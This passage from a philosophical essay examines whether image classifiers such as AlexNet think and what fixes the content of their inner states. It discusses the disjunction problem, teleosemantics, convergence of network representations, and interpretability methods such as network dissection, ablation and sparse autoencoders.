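Thought may not require consciousness, though some people would say that a classifier can't think because it isn't conscious, whatever the structure of its output. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines concepts in terms of conscious thought, but allows that they may also occur in unconscious processing. Block's border between perception and cognition doesn't depend on whether either is conscious, and Quilty-Dunn and colleagues look for logical inference in automatic processes outside conscious control. If such inference exists, not everything that deserves to be called thought requires consciousness. Someone could reserve the word for conscious thinking, but whether a classifier thinks would then depend on which theory of consciousness is true. On the global workspace theory, for example, a state is conscious when many systems, such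 as those for reasoning and reporting, have access to it. A plain classifier has no such systems, so it would fail this test for much the same reason that it fails the others.

### Infants and animals

Strict criteria for thought may exclude too much. Davidson held that creatures without language have no beliefs, but most people find it hard to accept this about a one-year-old or a chimpanzee. Requiring thinkers to use logical operators such as "or" causes a similar problem. In one experiment that Block describes, researchers hid a sticker in one of two cups on the right and another in a single cup on the left, then let children look in only one cup. Three-year-olds chose the left-hand cup, which was certain to contain a sticker, only half the time, and so did great apes in the same task. This suggests that they did not represent the sticker on the right as being in one cup or the other.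 But three-year-olds talk about what they want and where things are, so if they lack a full grasp of "or", thought can't require it.

Against Block, Beck doubts that format can mark the border between perception and thought. Infants and animals reason, plan and decide with very little logic, and they often rely on graded representations of quantity, which are iconic by Block's own definition. Block can reply that cognition typically but not always has the structure of a sentence, and that animals may get by with simpler means. An animal that treats "present" and "absent" as opposites, and knows that gazelles stay away when lions are about, can see a lion and expect no gazelle without having a symbol for "not". This seems right, but it means that the strict criteria describe one sophisticated kind of thought rather than conditions that every thought must meet. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues do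 not offer their marks as such conditions.

Relaxing the criteria for thought strengthens the case for infants and apes much more than the case for classifiers. The infants in the screen experiments remembered an object they could no longer see and expected it to reappear looking much the same. Many animals also meet Camp's weaker conditions. A plain classifier retains no information between pictures and forms no expectations.

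Solitary wasps are a closer comparison. Hanks was willing to credit trained wasps with judgements, but Block thinks solitary wasps may have perception without thought. They see well, but they live short lives of mostly fixed routines and show little sign of learning from reward. A *Sphex* wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she checks inside. In a well-known but somewhat exaggerated account, an observer moved the cricket a few inches each time, and the wasp put it back and checked again, on one occasion forty times. In the most systematic study Block cites, 10 of 31 wasps kept repeating the routine until the experiment ended, but another 10 broke out of it.

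Block offers *Sphex* wasps only as candidates for animals that perceive without thinking. Paper wasps, which live in ranked groups, can apparently do more, inferring that A is over C from A over B and B over C. If *Sphex* wasps do lack thought, skilful recognition is poor evidence of thought in anything else. But even a *Sphex* wasp uses what she sees to find the cricket and drag it back, which is more than a plain classifier does with a label.

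## What makes an inner state about ostriches

AlexNet's ostrich score can stand for ostriches in general only if it is about ostriches. The score rises when someone shows the network an ostrich, but this doesn't establish that it is about ostriches. It also rises for some things that aren't ostriches, and any photograph of an ostrich shows other things too.

### Why correlation does not fix content

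The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever it reliably varies with. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability* that this may be too permissive. A person's heart rate carries information about how excited they are, and green leaves carry information about past sunlight, but few people would say a leaf is about sunlight.

The theory also makes error impossible. Suppose the ostrich score is high for ostriches and occasionally for an emu in haze. We would call the high score for the emu a mistake, but if the score means whatever raises it, then it means "ostrich or emu in haze" and is correct for the emu. Every apparent mistake adds another item to what the score means. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the logician's word for an "or" statement. A theory of content has to explain why the score means "ostrich" and not the longer list. Calling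 the emu an abnormal cause doesn't solve the problem unless the theory also explains what makes it abnormal.

Correlation also doesn't settle which step on a causal path an inner state represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that the path from a dog to a brain state runs through the light the dog reflects and the image on the retina, so the brain state varies with those too. With a classifier, the ostrich reflects light, a camera turns the light into a file, and a program shrinks the file to 150,528 numbers. The classifier's score varies with every step, and most closely with the last. Baker and colleagues describe a similar puzzle about cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a bit of texture, and correlation gives no reason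 to choose one over the others.

One reason to think the score is about ostriches rather than pixel patterns is that the patterns have nothing simple in common except that they come from ostriches. Herrnstein and colleagues said roughly the same about the trees in their pigeon experiments. However, the network's weights determine exactly which sets of 150,528 pixel values raise the score, so "one of those sets" is a definite candidate for what the score means, even if it is an unhelpful one.

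### A bird detector and a savannah detector

Suppose a classifier has only two labels, "ostrich" and "crane". Every ostrich photograph in its training set shows savannah, and no crane photograph does. Near the top of the network, one unit has an activation $b$ of 1 when an ostrich is in the picture and 0 otherwise. Another has an activation $s$ of 1 for savannah and 0 otherwise. The ostrich score leads the crane score by

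$$d = w_b\,b + w_s\,s - 5$$

and softmax turns this lead into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$ for "ostrich".

In every training photograph $b$ equals $s$, so only the sum of the two weights affects the loss. If the sum is 10, the lead is 5 for every ostrich photograph and −5 for every crane photograph, so the correct label always gets a probability of 0.993 and the loss is always 0.007. A pure bird detector, with weights of 10 and 0, has the same loss as a pure savannah detector, with weights of 0 and 10, and no amount of training on these photographs favours one over the other. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent produces neither detector. The two units always have the same output, so the slope of the loss is the same for both weights, and they rise together towards 5 and 5.

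The three networks differ only on pictures unlike those in the training set. For an ostrich on a beach, the bird detector gives "ostrich" a probability of 0.993, the savannah detector gives it 0.007, and the evenly weighted network gives it 0.5. For an empty savannah, the first two probabilities are swapped. Real training sets are more varied, and researchers can measure how far a network relies on backgrounds. But ostriches always appear with some other feature, even if it is only a long bare neck.

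If a state's content is whatever the state varied with during training, then the three networks' states have the same content, and we can't tell whether they are about the bird or the savannah. We could also count whatever *would* raise the score, including pictures that the network has never processed. This distinguishes the bird detector from the savannah detector, but then neither could be wrong, because anything that raised its score would be part of its content.

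Fodor's solution, called asymmetric dependence, was that some causal links depend on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* gives the example of a state caused by horses and, on dark nights, by cows. If cows cause it only because horses do, and not the other way round, the state means "horse". In the savannah detector, ostrich photographs raise the score only because they show savannah. Setting $w_s$ to zero would break both links, but moving every ostrich to a beach would break only the ostrich link. The state therefore means "savannah", which seems right. A high score for an empty savannah is then correct, and only the displayed label "ostrich" is wrong.

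The evenly weighted network is a harder case because removing either weight leaves the other link in place. Neither link depends on the other, so the state seems to mean "ostrich or savannah" after all. The question of distance also returns, because ostriches raise a classifier's score only through pixels, and the same pixels would raise it whatever their source. By this test, the state therefore seems to be about pixels rather than ostriches. A defender of Fodor could correctly reply that no particular pattern is essential, since an ostrich can produce many others, but the link from ostriches to the score still depends on the whole set of patterns.

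### Content from function

Teleosemantic theories start from a state's function. A heart's function is to pump blood, although it also makes a noise, and a heart that pumps badly still has that function. Similarly, if evolution or learning selected a mechanism for producing a state that indicates horses, the mechanism malfunctions when a zebra triggers that state.

The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan developed different versions of the view that a state's function determines what it is about. On Dretske's version, a state is about what it has acquired the function of indicating. This does not help much in the savannah example, because the state indicated both the bird and the grassland during training, and either would explain why the loss fell. Millikan's version puts more weight on whatever uses the state and on what has to be true for that use to succeed. If engineers kept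 one version of a classifier because a drone that relied on it managed to follow ostriches, the state would be about the birds on this approach, since the drone could not have followed an ostrich that wasn't there, however much savannah there was. A plain classifier has no such system relying on it, so this argument does not apply to it.

Both versions make content depend on history, and Donald Davidson's story of Swampman shows how odd this can seem. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. Swampman walks and talks like the original, but neither evolution nor learning has shaped him, so on the classical theories his inner states are about nothing.

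The classifier equivalent of Swampman would be a network whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match AlexNet's. It would give every photograph the same scores as AlexNet, but its states, unlike AlexNet's, would have no content. The states of an ordinary copy of AlexNet would have content, because AlexNet's training explains why the copy has its weights. The conclusion about the accidental network is easier to accept than the one about Swampman, probably because few of us feel sure that a classifier's states are about anything.

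Landau and Keren recommend Nicholas Shea's response. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they can acquire it once he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and settles into patterns of success and failure. Functions can therefore come from learning or design as well as evolution, which matters for classifiers because they have no biological ancestors.

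By this standard, training plausibly does give AlexNet's ostrich direction a function. Training adjusted the network's weights to raise the ostrich score for certain photographs because doing so lowered the loss. A function may require successful behaviour, and a plain classifier does little besides produce labels, but the ostrich direction helps it produce the right ones. Nothing adjusts the accidental network's weights, so it gets no such feedback. It might still acquire a function if people tried it, found that it worked and kept it for that reason.

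### Ostriches or labels

If training gives an inner state its function, the state's content depends on what counted as success in training. Strictly, training succeeded when the output matched the label a person had given the photograph. The function of the ostrich score might therefore be to predict what labellers wrote rather than to indicate ostriches.

There is a good case that a classifier's inner state is about what people label "ostrich" rather than about ostriches. The loss would penalise a network for correctly identifying a crane that people had labelled "ostrich". It also rewards a network for giving the label "tiger cat" to the tigers that ImageNet files under that name. Freiesleben's account of the loss supports this view too, since the best possible output depends on how often people call a bird like the one pictured an ostrich, not on what the bird is.

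On the other side, the labels were only a means of marking what was in the pictures. ImageNet's labellers were trying to do that, and engineers who find wrong labels correct them. Similarly, a child who learns the word "dog" through a parent's approval learns a word for dogs, not for whatever the parent approves of calling a dog. Cappelen and Dever, who treat training as a replacement for naming, would also say that the output is about ostriches. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp 2026) offers a similar account, in which a representation is about the things that were involved in the right way in producing it. If one person photographs a dog and another describes it, the photograph and the description are both about the dog because it was involved in producing them.

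The comparison with the child is weaker than it looks. Children also meet dogs, vets and other people, so they can find out that their parents were wrong, but only labels ever corrected AlexNet. The training process on its own therefore fits the label reading slightly better, while the purposes of the people who set it up favour the ostrich reading. Shea's version allows functions to come from both learning and design, so it doesn't settle which reading is correct.

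The choice affects which scores count as mistakes. Suppose the savannah detector gives a high ostrich score to a picture of empty savannah and to a picture of a crane on savannah that labellers mistook for an ostrich.

| What the high score means | Empty savannah | Crane that labellers called an ostrich |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever raises the score is present | Correct | Correct |
| There is savannah | Correct | Correct |
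| People would label this "ostrich" | Mistaken | Correct |
| There is an ostrich | Mistaken | Mistaken |

The label reading allows for error, so it solves part of the disjunction problem. But it also implies that the network can't be right when all the labellers are wrong.

Networks that learn without labels, such as DINOv3, avoid this question because their training doesn't give them the function of predicting anyone's words. But it doesn't clearly give them the function of indicating ostriches either. The training program alters the photographs, and the savannah often survives those changes as well as the bird does.

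### Whether networks that agree have found real categories

Perhaps agreement between networks can determine what an inner state is about, even though a single network's history cannot. If networks with different designs and training data all sort things into the same categories, the simplest explanation might be that those categories exist in the world.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows. In the paper's analogy, training data are the shadows, and networks increasingly recover the real things that cast them. The paper compares this to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth.

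The researchers measured agreement by giving two networks the same pictures and finding each picture's nearest neighbours in each network's activation space. If one network's three nearest neighbours for an ostrich photograph are an emu, a rhea and a crane, and the other's are an emu, a crane and a haystack, two of the three match and the score for that photograph is 0.67. The overall score is the average over all the pictures. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wider range of visual tasks had higher agreement scores with one another. Language models that were better at predicting text also had higher agreement scores with vision models, when the researchers compared the neighbours of captions with the neighbours of the pictures they described.

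Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations will serve for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also prove a result about an idealised world in which every event shows up one-to-one in every kind of data. Certain networks that learn which observations occur close together would all arrive at the same similarities, apart from a constant:

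$$K(a,b) = \ln \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This compares how often two observations occur together with how often they would by chance. If ostriches make up 1 per cent of observations, savannah makes up 2 per cent, and the two occur together in 1 per cent of cases, the ratio is 0.01 to 0.0002, or 50, and $K$ is 3.9. Two such networks would therefore both place ostriches and savannah close together. They would have learned something true about the world, but their agreement would not separate the bird from its surroundings.

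A plain classifier is also not the best candidate for convergence. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that must do many things well, and they accept that a system with one narrow purpose may take shortcuts. When models that had learned from pictures paired with text were trained further on ImageNet labels, their representations became less similar to those of language models.

### How much of the agreement is real

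*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some measures of agreement rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. In wide layers, unrelated activations look somewhat similar by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

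Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the data, so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, and repeating the whole comparison many times. This gives a threshold $\tau$ that chance rarely exceeds. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

so a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On one common measure of global similarity, which compares the overall layout of two spaces, the correlation between agreement and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart things are. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis and present it as a refinement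 of the Platonic one.

Later papers disagree about how much agreement this leaves. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbour agreement between an image model and a text model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. With more pictures to choose from, the image model can match a car to another in the same pose, while the text model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. The two models still agreed on broad categories. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that better text models still agree more with image models, provided the captions are clean and informative. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that overlap between neighbours is one of the weaker kinds of agreement, while the Platonic hypothesis claims the strongest.

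Vision models agree rather well with each other. Gröger and colleagues' results do not contradict this, because they tested only pairs of vision and language models. Herbst and colleagues measured a peak neighbour agreement of 0.538 between two vision models, compared with 0.143 between a vision model and a language model. In Koepke and colleagues' larger collections, pairs of models that handled the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

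### What vision models have in common

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, studied what the agreement between vision models consists of. They gave 162 models 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they measured how similarly it represented every pair of photographs and broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions. A photograph's value on a dimension is zero or more, so a dimension works like a theme that each photograph has to some degree. They then scored each of the 8,100 dimensions by how consistently it appeared in other models.

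The scores for how widely dimensions were shared ran from almost 0 to 0.54. Separate analyses of the same model agreed at only about 0.84, so the most widely shared dimensions reached nearly two thirds of what was achievable. People looked at the 64 pictures with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and said what the pictures had in common. They found no clear theme in 78 per cent of the least widely shared dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most widely shared. Of the most widely shared dimensions, 80 per cent had a theme involving a kind of object or another meaningful category. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted how widely shared its dimensions were, and comparisons between architectures found no reliable difference.

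This is the best evidence that different vision models pick out similar categories even when their designs differ. It is weaker evidence that they pick out the objects themselves. In the most widely shared tenth of the dimensions, about 78 per cent of the variation was between kinds of object rather than between pictures of the same kind. Suppose a dimension has values of 0.9 and 0.8 for two ostrich photographs and 0.2 and 0.1 for two crane photographs. Then 98 per cent of its variation is between the two kinds. But a dimension that tracked savannah could have the same values if only the ostriches were standing on savannah.

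Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis with cluttered scenes and unusual viewpoints. Mostly the same models had widely shared dimensions, but this does not show what each dimension tracks. The less widely shared dimensions mattered just as much to how a model arranged the pictures, so the common categories are only part of what these networks learn.

Models whose dimensions were more widely shared were better at predicting activity in a part of the macaque brain that responds to objects, with a correlation of 0.74. They also better predicted which of three objects people would choose as the odd one out. Macaques never learned ImageNet's labels, so labels can't fully explain what the models share. But the monkeys and the models saw the same photographs, and a background that always accompanies an object could affect both.

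Ramidi and Scharp add that photographs are made for human eyes. Cameras record the light people can see, usually from head height, and the labels follow human conventions. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models, too, were mostly built for tasks people find useful. Networks could agree because they share these influences, just as students who used the same faulty textbook might give the same wrong answer.

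### Why similarity cannot settle content

Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks share much of their structure, but deny that this reveals the fundamental structure of reality. Pictures of dragons end up near pictures of serpents and monsters, and the word "dragon" has similar neighbours in English and Portuguese, although there are no dragons. They also bring up Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before it. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. Similarly, every network trained to date fits "ostrich" and "ostrich until 2050, crane afterwards" equally well, and adding more networks does not help decide between them.

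This is a good argument against a very strong claim, but a category can be real without being fundamental. Ostriches are a species whether or not they appear in the laws of physics, so a network that had picked them out would have found something real. The dragons show only that shared structure doesn't guarantee that a network has found something real.

Landau and Keren's objection matters more for classifiers. Measures of agreement compare how two networks arrange the same inputs, but an arrangement does not determine what any state in it is about. On the training photographs, for example, $b$ and $s$ are always equal, so the bird detector and the savannah detector produce the same scores and the same distance between any two photographs. Comparing those scores would show perfect agreement, even though one network responds to birds and the other to grassland. Pictures of ostriches on beaches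 would separate the two networks, but the difference would lie in how each responds to the bird and to the background. If two networks agreed closely on those pictures, their agreement score would not show whether both were tracking the bird or the background.

Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues' results, which they say show that larger models have more accidental correlations between activations and the properties under study. This overstates the results, since Gröger and colleagues compared models with each other and never matched activations to properties. The main argument doesn't depend on this claim, because even if every measured similarity were real, we would still need to know which part of the network does the representing, what later parts do with it, and how it contributes to success or failure at the task.

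## Where in the network a category is encoded

If a classifier has a state that is about ostriches, that state could be a single unit, a direction that combines many units, or a pattern spread over several layers. Freiesleben proposes that a part of a network represents a category if it is active when the network processes instances of the category and if removing or altering it changes the category's role in the network's predictions. For example, a part would represent addition if it were active whenever the network added numbers and the network could no longer add without it.

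Neither condition is enough alone. A unit might respond to every ostrich and have no effect on any label. The first condition must also require the part to respond less to other things. AlexNet's edge detectors are active for ostriches, and AlexNet would recognise ostriches badly without them, but the same is true of cranes and teapots.

The ostrich direction in AlexNet's final layer meets the second condition. In the earlier example with two units, the weights 0.8 and 0.6 gave a score of 10 to the ostrich photograph at (8, 6) and 6.2 to the crane at (7, 1). To remove the direction, we subtract from each point its own score times the weights. This moves the ostrich to (0, 0) and the crane to (2.04, −2.72), where both score 0. Every other photograph would also get the same "ostrich" score. The direction meets the first condition to the extent that the classifier is accurate. However, a direction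 that detected savannah would pass the test just as well on ordinary photographs, so the test can't replace a theory of content.

It is less clear whether smaller or earlier parts of the network also encode the category. Freiesleben names Olah and colleagues (2020) as perhaps the strongest defenders of the view that single units encode it, but argues that the evidence for this view is weak.

### Pictures that maximise a score

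Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, looked for the picture that would give a label the highest score. They took a trained network much like AlexNet, started from a blank image and repeatedly moved every pixel a small step in the direction that raised the score. The procedure resembles training, except that the pixels change and the weights stay fixed. It looks for the image $I$ that maximises

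$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert^2$$

where $S_c$ is the score for label $c$ and the second term stops the pixel values from growing without limit. If the score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the best image would be the weights themselves divided by $2\lambda$. A deep network has no such formula, so the method can only climb to a nearby peak.

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score rather than the softmax probability, because the probability can also rise when the other scores fall. In the earlier example, "ostrich" had a probability of 0.87. Lowering the crane and zebra scores to 0 would raise that probability to 0.99 without making the picture look any more like an ostrich.

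The resulting images show several aspects of a category's appearance at once. They show what can raise a score, but ordinary photographs may raise it in a different way.

Erhan and colleagues introduced the method in 2009 to study hidden units, and Olah and colleagues later used it on the hidden units of image classifiers. They described a unit that seemed to detect cars by combining units for windows, car bodies and wheels. But for another unit, the method produced pictures of cat heads, car fronts or bee bodies, depending on how the process started. They called such units polysemantic (having several meanings). Freiesleben objects that people tend to find familiar things in these strange pictures, and that the pictures provide no evidence about the unit's role in a prediction.

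In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) measured how clear such pictures are by generating 100 for each of several thousand units in AlexNet and asking volunteers whether each set had an object in common. For 59 per cent of the output units, at least four in five volunteers said yes, and the object they named nearly always matched the label. Only 4 per cent of units in the last convolutional layer and 3 per cent in the layer after it reached that level of agreement. The method therefore works well for output units, whose labels we already know, but poorly for units in these hidden layers, which have no labels.

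### Matching units to outlines

Network dissection is the outline test that found units for beds and trees in scene classifiers. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, applied it to nearly 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each convolutional unit, they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all the images. They enlarged the unit's coarse map of activations to the size of the image and marked every region above that level. Then they compared the marked regions with the outlines for each concept, using the ratio

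$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}$$

If a unit's marked regions cover 100 small squares, lamps cover 160, and 10 squares belong to both, the combined area is 250 squares and the ratio of overlap to combined area is 10/250, or 0.04. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its highest ratio for any concept was above 0.04, and named it after the concept with that ratio.

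Freiesleben finds this threshold surprisingly low and notes that even the paper's best examples reached only about 0.3. In the network with the most detectors, only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, and as many as 37 units matched "airplane".

The ratios are low partly because of the method. If lamps cover 5 per cent of all positions and a unit can mark only 0.5 per cent, the ratio can't exceed 0.1 even if every marked position is on a lamp. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not which networks had more of them. The ratio is therefore a reasonable way to compare networks, but a ratio just above 0.04 is weak evidence that a particular unit detects lamps. Volunteers who looked at units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer accepted 71 per cent of the names the method produced, compared with 91 per cent of names people had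 written.

### Units or directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, doubted that single units deserve special attention. They picked out the photographs that most activated a unit in AlexNet, and did the same for random directions, which mix many units in arbitrary proportions. The photographs in each set seemed to have something in common, whether they were chosen by unit or by random direction. The researchers suggested that the meaning is in the activation space as a whole rather than in individual units.

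Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the space, which replaces every unit with a mixture of units but keeps the distances between pictures the same. Suppose one unit responds to beds and another to lamps. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two mixtures, one equal to 0.71 times the sum of the activations and the other to 0.71 times their difference. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network classifies every picture as before. But when they randomly rotated the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, they found 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts using network dissection. If random directions were as meaningful as units, the number should have stayed about the same.

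Szegedy and colleagues relied on a few top pictures, which may explain the disagreement. The sum of the bed and lamp activations is highest for pictures that contain both, so its top pictures would all be bedrooms and look like a coherent category, even though the sum responds equally to a bed without a lamp and a lamp without a bed. Bau and colleagues provide better evidence because they used outlines across a whole collection of pictures. Their results suggest that units line up with familiar categories more than random directions do.

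However, the network doesn't need this alignment, since the rotated version is exactly as accurate. Freiesleben cites supporting experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, in which training a network to have less selective units could even improve its accuracy, and training it to have more selective units reduced its accuracy.

### Why a selective unit can be a poor detector

A unit that is active for most pictures of an object can still be a poor detector of that object if the object is rare. Suppose that 1 photograph in 1,000 shows an ostrich, and that a unit is active for 90 per cent of ostrich photographs and 1 per cent of all others. Among 100,000 photographs, it is active for 90 of the 100 that show ostriches and 999 of the 99,900 that don't. When the unit is active, the photograph therefore shows an ostrich in only 90 of 1,089 cases, or about 8 per cent.

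Gale and colleagues found the same pattern in AlexNet. Of the 60 photographs that most activated one unit, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, but these were about 5 per cent of the 1,241 Monarchs in the collection, and 72 others did not activate the unit at all. With the activation threshold low enough to include most of the Monarchs, over 99 per cent of the photographs above it showed something else. A researcher who looked only at the top 60 would call the unit a butterfly detector. Gale and colleagues concluded that the hidden layers of such networks contain no object detectors, though they accept that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is partly a matter of terminology.

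This is a good argument against calling the unit a butterfly detector, but it doesn't show that the layer fails to encode butterflies. An 8 per cent chance of an ostrich is still about 80 times the original chance. If a second unit is equally good and makes its errors independently, both are active for 81 of the 100 ostriches and about 10 of the other pictures, so 89 per cent of the pictures that activate both show an ostrich. Real units often make the same errors, so the gain would be smaller, but AlexNet's final layer combines 4,096 units. A category can therefore be easy to read from a layer in which no single unit is reliable.

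Some networks do learn perfectly selective units. Gale and colleagues describe small networks trained to remember several words at once, in which certain units responded to only one letter. Separate units may keep the remembered items from blending together. A classifier processes one picture at a time, so it has less need for separate units, but the difference between the two kinds of network might also be due to the small size of the memory networks.

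### Removing units

A unit's activity is evidence only about Freiesleben's first condition. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) tests the second by removing units, setting their output to zero. The network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "ski resort" and "runway". The researchers measured how well it could tell each kind from all the others, on a scale where guessing scores 50 per cent.

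The network scored 81.4 per cent on ski resorts. The four units in the last convolutional layer whose removal lowered this score most responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four lowered the score to 64.0 per cent, and removing the 20 most important lowered it to 53.5 per cent, close to guessing. The network's overall accuracy hardly changed. Removing the other 492 units instead left the ski resort score at 77.7 per cent. Results for the other scenes were similar. Removing the 20 units that mattered most to a scene reduced its score to 53.0 per cent on average.

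This helps explain an earlier dispute. Morcos and colleagues had found that highly selective units mattered little to a network's performance and might even harm it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reported that selectivity is a fairly good guide to how much a unit matters for particular categories. Both findings can be right, because a unit that matters for one label in 365 has almost no effect on average performance.

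In the earlier removal experiments, the affected category lost only about 8 per cent on average, and Freiesleben inferred that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. The 2020 results weaken that inference by showing that removing a small group can do much more damage than removing one unit. However, Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units for their effect on the score, not because they matched a concept. The experiment shows that the network relies mostly on a few units to recognise a ski resort, but it doesn't show that any of them represents ski resorts. It also can't fully test the snow unit, because the network has no label for snow whose accuracy could fall.

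One unit from the same layer came close to being an object detector. Its overlap with airplanes was 0.09, and a threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6 per cent accuracy, with both groups weighted equally. But only two of ImageNet's 1,000 labels are for airplanes, so if the unit was equally accurate on both groups, about 1 in 85 of the ImageNet pictures above the threshold would show an airplane.

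### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues introduced a method in 2018 for finding directions instead of units. To find a direction for "striped", a researcher runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network and records the activations of one layer. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary between the two groups of activations. The direction at right angles to this boundary is the concept activation vector.

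The researcher next checks whether moving a picture's activations slightly along the vector changes the score for a label. If the vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the zebra score rises by 2 per unit of the first activation and by 1 per unit of the second, the score rises by 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 per unit moved along the vector. Repeating this for many zebra photographs shows how consistently stripes raise the zebra score.

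This addresses both of Freiesleben's conditions, because the boundary tests whether the layer separates instances from other pictures, and the small changes test whether the direction affects the output. Kim and colleagues found that a network's score for "apron" depended on a direction for women. They also found that directions for colours and shapes were accurate in early layers, while those for more complex concepts became more accurate in later layers.

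The main weakness is the choice of examples. If basketballs are the only orange things in the researcher's pictures, the vector may represent orange rather than basketballs. Räz argues that every method of this kind has a similar problem, because a set of examples is only part of a concept's extension (the things it applies to), and many concepts with different meanings fit the same part. Network dissection can only choose from a fixed list of concepts. If people interpret the pictures instead, they may see an airplane where the network responds to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

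Räz suggests combining methods with different weaknesses, and using artificial images in which researchers control every property. Combining methods helps only when their errors are independent. If every airplane in every image collection is a shiny tube, all the methods could identify the category as "airplane" and all be wrong. Artificial images are more promising because researchers can create matte airplanes and shiny tubes that aren't airplanes.

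Concept vectors also can capture only what a flat boundary in a single layer can separate. Räz reports evidence from Yosinski and colleagues that some of what a network learns is spread over several layers. They kept some layers of a trained network fixed and retrained the others. The network did worse when they fixed only some of its middle layers than when they fixed all of them, apparently because retraining the rest split up layers that had learned to work together.

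### Dictionaries of directions

A researcher using concept vectors has to guess in advance which concepts to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by learning a large dictionary of directions from the network's activations.

They rest on the idea that a layer can hold more features than it has units, which also explains why units might be polysemantic. Suppose a layer with two units has to represent ostriches, teapots and lamps. It could use three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A picture of an ostrich gives the activations (1, 0). Reading along the other two directions gives −0.5 each, which rectification turns into 0, leaving only the ostrich reading of 1. If the picture shows an ostrich and a teapot, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for both fall to about 0.5. The scheme works well as long as few pictures contain both.

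A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the three directions from the two units. Its encoder turns a list of activations $\mathbf{e}$ into a much longer list $\mathbf{z}$, and its decoder turns $\mathbf{z}$ back into an approximation of $\mathbf{e}$:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{e} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{e}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$$

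Here $\sigma$ is a step such as rectification. Training makes the copy as accurate as possible while keeping most of the numbers in $\mathbf{z}$ at or near zero. Each number in $\mathbf{z}$ measures how strongly one dictionary item is present, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that item's direction. The items are unnamed, so a person or a language model has to guess what each one stands for from the pictures that activate it.

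In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) measured how well such guesses work for vision transformers. They divided each picture into 16 squares and had one model describe each square in words. A language model read the descriptions and activations for five pictures that strongly activated an item, then proposed a concept. It then predicted the item's activation in each square of five more such pictures and five random ones. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations, so perfect predictions would score 1.

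Every dictionary accounted for at least 89 per cent of the variation in the activations. But the average scores for their items ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the type of dictionary, the network and the pictures. Other common measures of how easy the items are to understand mostly disagreed with this score and with each other. Some scores may be low because the descriptions leave out much of what is in a picture. In a small survey, volunteers did the same task for two items, which most of them took to be about branches and water, and scored lower than the language model on both.

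A dictionary item that nobody can name might still be important to the network, as Boge's Actually Smart Hans Problem suggests. But even if a dictionary reproduces the activations accurately, its items may not correspond to categories like "ostrich".

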